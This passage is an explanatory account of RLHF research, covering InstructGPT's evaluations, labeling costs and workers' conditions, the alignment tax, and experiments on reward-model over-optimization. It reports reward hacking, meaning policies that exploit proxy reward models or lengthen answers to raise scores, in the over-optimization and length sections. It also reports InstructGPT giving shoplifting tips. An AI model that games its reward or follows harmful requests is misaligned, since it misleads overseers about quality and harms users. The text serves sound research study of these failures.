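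FLAN and T0 are collections of public research tasks with instructions attached. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. InstructGPT beat both resulting models, but they had different training data and no reinforcement learning, so either difference could have contributed. The supervised model also learned only by imitation, so comparing it with the FLAN and T0 models removes reinforcement learning as a factor. The FLAN model won 29.8% of the time against the supervised model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. Training on about 13,000 answers written for the purpose thus served customers better than training on a million examples of tasks that are easy to grade. This supports the argument for moving away from those tasks, but it is evidence about training data. No model in the study was trained with BLEU or ROUGE as a reward, so the study does not test human preferences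 against an automatic metric. The summarization experiments remain better evidence for that comparison.

The other weakness is the choice of judges. Most of the results come from the contractors who had produced the training data, so a model that had learned their particular tastes would do well. Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. Their preferences were similar, so InstructGPT probably did not succeed only by pleasing its own trainers. But the new contractors came from the same two suppliers, and none of the judges had written the prompts or could see what a customer wanted the answer for. Their ratings may therefore differ from how useful the answers were to the people who asked.

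### How much reinforcement learning added

InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Its 73.4% win rate over the supervised model is the study's closest measure of the effect of reinforcement learning alone. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the 85% win rate over GPT-3 is a gap of 1.7 and the 73.4% win rate is a gap of 1.0, so a little over half of the total improvement would be due to reinforcement learning.

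That estimate is rough because the gaps between models in this study don't add up. Adding InstructGPT's lead over the supervised model to the supervised model's lead over FLAN and T0 implies that InstructGPT should beat FLAN about 87% of the time and T0 about 88%. In direct comparisons, it beat them 78% and 79% of the time. InstructGPT also beat prompted GPT-3 slightly less often than it beat the supervised model, although labelers generally preferred the supervised model to prompted GPT-3. The difference between those two win rates is within the margin of error, but the FLAN and T0 discrepancies look too large for chance alone.

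The supervised model was also at a disadvantage in the comparison. It had learned from one example answer for each of about 13,000 prompts, while the reward model had learned from several ranked answers for each of 33,000. About 89% of the supervised model's prompts came from labelers, whereas customers supplied 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of those used for PPO and testing. So part of the 73.4% may reflect more human work and more practice on the kind of request in the test, rather than any advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation. Stiennon and colleagues had left out a comparison with equal labeling effort because of its cost, and the InstructGPT paper also lacks one.

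Length may also have helped. Half of the example answers to labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and a model trained to imitate them could easily learn to give short answers. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, their win rates fell by about five points. Ouyang and colleagues report no such adjustment.

OpenAI said the InstructGPT models that customers used in January 2022 were trained on the same human data as the research models, but with "a similar but slightly different training method". It later explained that it had trained text-davinci-002, another model in the series, by supervised fine-tuning on people's example answers and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI still used human judgement to select the training data, but it used no reward model or PPO. These differences make it harder to treat the product's success as proof of the research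 method. The win rates in the table are for the research models.

### Invented facts and TruthfulQA

In some tasks, such as summarizing a document, the answer should use only information in the prompt. On these closed-domain tasks, labelers found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 had not gone through the imitation step, so that step could account for some or all of the improvement.

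Results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, depended on whether language models or people graded the answers. Language models trained as graders classified 25.1% of the large GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 68.9% of InstructGPT's. When people did the grading, Ouyang and colleagues found improvements they described as "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size. They thank two researchers for pointing out that the automatic graders had overstated the gains. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

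A model can also score well on truth by saying little. When models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the automatic graders classified 92.8% of one 6-billion-parameter model's answers as true, but only 18.7% as both true and informative. That model was trained with PPO without the pretraining term.

### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the team gave models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and scored the continuations with a program called Perspective. The table gives average toxicity for the 175-billion-parameter models, where lower is better.

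| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the instructions asked for respectful output, and human ratings showed the same pattern. Even then, the supervised model did practically as well, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to the reduction. Human raters judged the supervised model's continuations the least toxic, but also the least plausible and least preferred. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or broken, which may explain their low toxicity.

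The bias evaluation used pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as a mechanic who is "he" in one and "she" in the other. Scores measure the model's uncertainty between the two sentences, from 0 if it is sure of one to 1 if it gives both the same probability. On one set of pairs, InstructGPT showed no improvement, scoring 0.413 to GPT-3's 0.410. When the models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.243, while GPT-3 scored 0.362.

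By this measure, InstructGPT became more biased when it was asked to be respectful. But the measure cannot distinguish prejudice from confidence, because a model that firmly expects mechanics to be women gets the same score as one that firmly expects them to be men. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model was more certain of its choices, but they found no clear pattern in which sentences it favoured.

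### Helpful in training, harmless in evaluation

The bottom row of the toxicity table follows from the instructions given to labelers. While collecting the training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned that priority. For the final evaluation, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the researchers "really care about".

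A reward that puts helpfulness first will favour a model that writes offensive text when asked, and better training on that reward will make the model more likely to do so. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 only listed other questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. The researchers describe this tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

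The InstructGPT team had reasons for putting off training the model to refuse harmful requests. Whether an output is harmful depends on its use, and toxic text can even be useful, for example to train a program that detects it. Risks vary between products, so a single rule about what to refuse might suit none of them, and a model trained to refuse could start turning down innocent requests. The team had at one stage asked labelers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text.

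The change of standard makes the 85% win rate a little more convincing, because the judges were not simply applying the instructions used to collect the training data. But the win rate is very weak evidence about safety. Most customer prompts did not force a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelers flagged sexual content, violence and abuse too rarely for the team to find any significant difference between the models.

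OpenAI's later answer was to score the two qualities separately. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training of GPT-5, in which one reward model gives an answer a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1 and another gives it a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1. For safety-related prompts, the reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

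An answer with detailed advice on shoplifting might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and so receive a reward of 0. A refusal that points the user to a food bank might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and receive 0.5. A curt refusal would receive less, because constructive alternatives raise the helpfulness score. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training a model simply to comply or refuse. In their controlled comparison, it made answers safer when a request could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe when the request was openly malicious. The method depends on a written policy that defines what is unsafe, so someone still has to make the decisions that the InstructGPT team postponed, but helpfulness and safety can be scored separately instead of being combined in a single ranking.

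### When labelers reward hedging

Other failures came from instructions that seemed sensible. The researchers told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a model's willingness to admit what it doesn't know. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and only then suggested that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers tended to choose answers that hedged and that the reward model learned to favor them. If so, the reward model favored hedging even when the question didn't call for it.

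InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories. The labeler instructions for the final evaluation included a very similar response as an example of a bad answer. Asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a model should correct the premise instead of replying "It's not totally clear." Ouyang and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They thought that deliberately collecting prompts that cause the model to fail could greatly reduce both this problem and the hedging.

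What InstructGPT learned from the reward carried over to some kinds of requests that were rare in training. It could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of the data was in English and very little involved code. The evidence is a handful of examples the researchers chose to illustrate the point. In one, InstructGPT answered a request in Swedish for a story about a frog mostly in English.

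### What later recipes kept and changed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the three steps the canonical RLHF pipeline, but adds that production teams rarely run it only once and keep updating their preference data and reward models. The source of the reward has changed more. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage but collects no new human judgements. It takes prompts from a public preference dataset, but its reinforcement learning ignores the human choices in that dataset and uses scores from an existing open reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that judges the policy's answer against another answer to the same prompt. Its developers subtracted a penalty for length because the reward model favoured long answers, and their first attempt collapsed when the policy learned to exploit it. They also checked the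 finished model with human raters. Automated comparisons predicted that it would beat a rival, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and people preferred it 56.3% of the time. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a reward model, which is possible because a program can check the answer to every prompt used. Most of the prompts that OpenAI's customers typed into the Playground could not be checked this way.

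## Cost accounts: labour, money, computing and lost abilities

When no program can check an answer, developers have to pay someone to judge it. ROUGE avoids most of that expense because, once a reference text exists, scoring another summary takes very little computing. The references for the Reddit experiments were free because users had already written them, but for most other tasks developers would have to pay people to write them.

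Using a reward model instead of human graders saves more money the longer training runs. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, each final policy wrote a million summaries during reinforcement learning. At an assumed 50 cents a judgement, paying people to grade every summary would have cost $500,000 per run. At the same price, the 64,832 comparisons in their dataset would cost about $32,000.

### The price of a comparison

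Published prices for human labels differ by more than a factor of ten. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, puts each human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, and together completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That makes roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgements, at a total cost of about $8,000 to $80,000.

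*Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that annotating one example costs $0.50 to $1.00. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing the cost of crowd workers for a 2022 dataset, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Those workers held conversations meant to provoke harmful answers, which probably takes longer than choosing between two finished texts, so the figure may be high for ordinary comparisons.

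For their Reddit experiments, Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour. They report "thousands of labeler hours" but give neither the exact total nor the wage. If labelers worked 2,000 to 5,000 hours at $15 an hour, each comparison would have taken roughly two to five minutes and cost $0.46 to $1.16.

Labels cost far more than a simple training run that uses them. *Balancing the Budget* describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a graphics processor (GPU) rented at $1.75 an hour. Annotating those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Reinforcement learning with PPO needs much more computing. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took the equivalent of one GPU running for about 320 days. That would cost about $13,400 at the same hourly rate, although the rate is for a newer chip.

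These prices encourage developers to spend less on checking judgments. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per comparison so they could cover as many comparisons as possible. When three labelers judged the same pair, their majority choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. Ouyang and colleagues also had most InstructGPT comparisons judged by only one contractor each "for cost reasons". They note that a second judgment could show where labelers disagree, and therefore where one model is unlikely to suit everyone.

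Buying more comparisons brings diminishing returns. Each doubling of the Reddit data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. At 50 cents per comparison, the next doubling would have cost another $32,000 and the one after that $65,000. Curation also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model.

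Buying only a small number of comparisons can even make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on growing samples of the Reddit comparisons, first by imitating the preferred summaries and then with DPO. Before this training, an AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time. After 230 comparisons, worth about $300 at their price, the rate was 20%. It returned to its starting level only at about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, and reached 53% at 12,000. Two other models started near zero on this task, so their scores had little room to fall, and the dip may affect only models that already have the skill.

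Lambert observes that human labour costs roughly the same from year to year while language models get better and cheaper. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, a comparison written and judged by AI cost one or two cents.

### Why OpenAI called the computing cost modest

Ouyang and colleagues compared the computing used to train InstructGPT with that used to train GPT-3. They measured both in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day.

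| Training stage, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes the cost of this training as modest compared with pretraining. Judged by labelers' preferences, the training improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. The paper suggests that, for the requests OpenAI's customers made, spending on human feedback was more cost-effective than training larger models.

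The paper says that data collection and experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but it gives no figures for them. The 60 petaflop/s-days cover only the training of a single model, not the wages of about 40 contractors or the time of the researchers who screened them, wrote their instructions and answered their questions. The ratio also depends on who pays for pretraining. For a university group that downloads a pretrained model for free, human comparisons may be the largest expense.

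Developers also have to buy fresh comparisons as the policy changes, because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models in four rounds, on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. About 12,000 of the roughly 17,600 comparisons added in the last round involved summaries by policies that had trained on the previous round's reward model. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human judgements. ROUGE does not have to be updated with new comparisons, although it too becomes less informative as the policy improves.

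### What the main laboratories spend

Spending has since grown far beyond these experiments. Garrett Lord estimates that each leading AI company spends around $1 billion a year on human data, according to *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025). Lord runs Handshake, which sells such data, so he has an interest in the market looking large.

Figures for other sellers fit that scale, though. *Feeding the machine* gives reported annual revenues of more than $1 billion for Surge AI and $870 million for Scale AI. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that another seller, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each on average.

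Preference comparisons account for an unknown part of this money. *Feeding the machine* calls preference data "a crude signal", and buyers increasingly want professionals to write example answers and the criteria for judging them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, a comparison that took an attorney five minutes would cost about $33, many times the prices in the research papers.

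Few workers earn that much. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board's running count, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 rates across 49 platforms. Rates vary widely even within a field. For law, medicine and finance work open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. These are advertised rates, and a worker's income also depends on how many paid hours are available.

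### Labelers' pay and conditions

The InstructGPT labelers seem to have been content. In an anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that their pay was fair, and none disagreed. All 19 were glad to have done the work, though six found it repetitive. About half of the contractors did not reply, and the researchers who ran the survey also supervised the work.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union and an advocacy group, found much worse conditions. It surveyed 160 US data workers, whose jobs included rating search results as well as work on AI models. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waits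 eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.80 an hour once waiting time is counted. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

The survey did not use a random sample, and its organizers campaign for data workers, so its percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Other accounts describe some of the same insecurity among better-paid workers. Surge's platform paid around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*, but faces a lawsuit in California over unpaid wages and treating workers as contractors rather than employees.

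The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), follows a Mercor worker whom it calls Katya. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. Two days after she started, her project stopped without warning. Mercor later offered her work evaluating chatbot conversations. The induction was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

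Such conditions may affect the reward as well as the workers. In the union survey, more than half of those given a set time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. The survey recorded workers' own assessments and did not measure errors. But a reward model is trained on hurried choices along with the rest, and mistakes may go unnoticed when only one labeler judges each comparison.

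Accounts of AI labour often group preference labelling with content moderation, although the work and its harms differ. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour reading and labelling violent and sexual text to train a toxic-content filter for OpenAI. They were not comparing a model's answers, so their pay is not evidence of what a preference comparison costs.

### The alignment tax and its repair

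RLHF can also make a model lose some of the abilities it had before, which researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried about this partly for safety reasons, because people might choose a less well-behaved model if it were better at the tasks they needed.

Ouyang and colleagues found that training with PPO alone made their models worse than GPT-3 on four public tests. These were SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage, such as counting or adding), HellaSwag (common sense) and French-to-English translation. To repair this, they added the pretraining term to InstructGPT's objective. Training used eight pretraining examples for every output the policy generated, or about two million examples in all.

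This reduced the performance losses on all four tests and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little change in labelers' preferences. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

Increasing the KL penalty, which already holds the policy near its starting model, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on SQuAD or DROP, though it would have been a simpler fix. Penalizing distance from the original GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model gave similar results.

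The two terms apply to different text, which probably explains the difference. The KL penalty compares the models only on the policy's replies to customers' prompts. It limits the changes the reward is meant to produce but does little to protect skills that those prompts seldom require. The pretraining term covers many kinds of text and does not directly penalize changes in how the model answers customers.

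Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax depended on model size. They trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless, then gave them standard language tests. The small models scored much worse than before. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the test included no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it included some. The training also improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code.

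The choice of tests may help explain why OpenAI saw losses and Anthropic did not. Model size can't, because OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's. Anthropic's tests were mostly multiple choice, while SQuAD, DROP and translation require the model to write an answer, which a program typically scores by its overlap with a reference. A model trained to please people may answer in a full sentence where the reference has two words, and lose points for it. Some of the measured losses could therefore come from the same weakness in automatic metrics that led researchers to use human preferences.

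OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports the view that large models keep their knowledge after RLHF. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after.

### Less varied answers

Exams do not measure every ability a model can lose. A model that tells the same joke each time would score as well as one that tells a hundred different ones, but customers who want stories or ideas might notice the lack of variety.

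Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They sampled 16 summaries of each post and compared their wording and meaning. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than those from a model trained only by imitation, but the RLHF model also performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input. Trading variety for reliability in this way may make sense for summaries, because a reader usually needs only one.

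Part of the cause may be in the comparisons themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that labelers prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. They represent this preference, which they call typicality bias, as an addition to the true reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The starting model's probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as the measure of familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

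$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the starting model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Without the bias, training would leave those shares unchanged. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from pairs of answers that labelers had rated equally correct, and got 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model they used to measure familiarity. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7, and the first joke's share rises to about 94%.

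The estimate may overstate the bias, because familiar wording can be easier to read, an advantage that correctness ratings don't measure. Typicality bias is also not the only possible cause of narrowing. Choshen and colleagues trained a translation model on BLEU, without labelers, and reinforcement learning still narrowed it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly. This suggests that RLHF hides some of a model's range without erasing it.

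Developers can also change the training pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt, then used a good but unusual answer as the preferred one and a common, bad answer as the rejected one. This raised the diversity of stories by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of ordinary methods.

Neither remedy deals with models becoming similar to one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. Nearly all the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The models share much of their pretraining text as well as their training methods, so the experiment cannot show how much RLHF contributed.

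### Less reliable confidence

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure the failure to achieve this by sorting answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of answers and weighted by the number of answers in each group. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an ECE of 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after RLHF. The gap thus grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points, even though accuracy on exams hardly changed.

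The two kinds of training reward different probabilities. Suppose that on questions of a certain type, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time. Under the imitation loss, the best probability for A is exactly 0.7. Now suppose a reinforcement learning reward pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that chooses A with probability $p$ earns on average

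$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The KL penalty softens this only a little. If the policy starts at 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.1, its best probability for A is about 0.992. Human preferences are not essential to this argument, since any reward that pays only for the answer has the same effect, including one from an exact check.

When a developer only needs usable probabilities, a simple correction may be enough. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that raising an RLHF model's sampling temperature to 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on several tests. This setting divides the logarithm of the odds between two answers by 2.5, so the probability of 0.992 in the example would fall to about 0.87.

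That correction doesn't help a user who reads "I am certain" in a reply. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were right. Adjusting the reward to counter this tendency produced policies that stated their confidence more accurately and performed about as well as those trained with ordinary PPO.

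## Experiments on reward models: what happens when the score is pushed too far

A reward model that overrates confident answers does limited harm in a short training run, because the policy changes little. Longer training can lead to over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues looked for the point where quality starts to fall by training several policies on an early version of their reward model. They varied the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

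Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that labelers would like them more and more. Eventually its scores became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

One heavily trained policy reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 18 for the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics and old scars followed almost the same template but still gave the rough gist of each post.

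ROUGE has the same problem, but worse. In the best-of-N comparison, which went up to 2,048 summaries per post, quality under ROUGE peaked early and then seemed to fall much faster than under the learned reward. Quality also drops under a learned reward, but only after more optimization.

### A reward model in place of the labelers

Finding the turning point with human labelers is expensive because detecting a small change in quality takes many judgements, and researchers need these measurements at many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the labelers with a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work. They called it the gold model and treated its score as true quality within the experiment.

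1. A policy, already fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers, writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the higher scorer counts as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. The researchers train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. These are the proxies. They learn which answer won but never see the gold scores.
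4. The researchers optimize the policy against a proxy, by best-of-N sampling or by PPO, and the gold model scores the results.

They then looked for formulas that relate the gold score to the distance the policy has moved. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best fits were

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

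$R$ is the average gold score minus the starting policy's average, in standard deviations. The fitted numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can differ between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ is how fast that gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $N = 60{,}000$ and found that the formula still held. That is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

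The best-of-N curve has a slope of $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For example, with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
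| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, most of the gain comes from the first 16 answers, and the decline is so slow that the gold score would not return to its starting level until $N$ reached about 200 billion. PPO can move much further from the initial policy, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d$.

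### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same spread. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects equally for quality and for error, so on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. Training would improve answers less than it appeared to, but it wouldn't make them worse.

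The true score falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the text the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They think errors of this kind account for most of $\beta$.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. For PPO, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, so only the change in $\beta$ moved the peak. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$; in another example with invented values, where $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raise the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

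More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it a lot.

The study compared only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

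### What a model judge cannot show

Gao and colleagues list the answers that one small proxy scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the top one was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 to 1,000 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

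The riddle illustrates the main limitation of the method, though it is only one example and the researchers warn that individual questions don't follow the average trend. The curves measure how far the proxies depart from the gold model, which is itself a fitted reward model. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the experiment records longer answers as a real improvement. Shared errors are likely, because the proxies learned from the gold model's choices and use the same GPT-3 design. Human ratings of quality might therefore fall earlier than the gold score.

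Labelers' choices can also differ from what people really want, and experiments with a synthetic judge do not capture that difference. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can. The general shape of the curves is better supported, since Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human labelers.

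### Length and other shortcuts

The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was worse than people at recognizing an improvement when it made a summary shorter, but about as good when it made the summary longer. The model scored the longer version higher 89.2% of the time, and people preferred it 88.6% of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's improvement comes from longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences. Language models simulating human judges determined the win rates.

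| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

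Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by sorting answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards within each group. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because PPO made the answers so long that few could be compared with the originals. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%. Even so, most of the reward gained on WebGPT and RLCD came from longer answers.

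The length-only reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length, and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer than that. It did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

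Always choosing the longer answer would match only 55.7% of the WebGPT preference labels. But among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the WebGPT reward model's score was 0.72. The model remained close to undecided on most training pairs. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the real reasons for a choice are hard to learn, a model can still lower its loss a little by relying on length.

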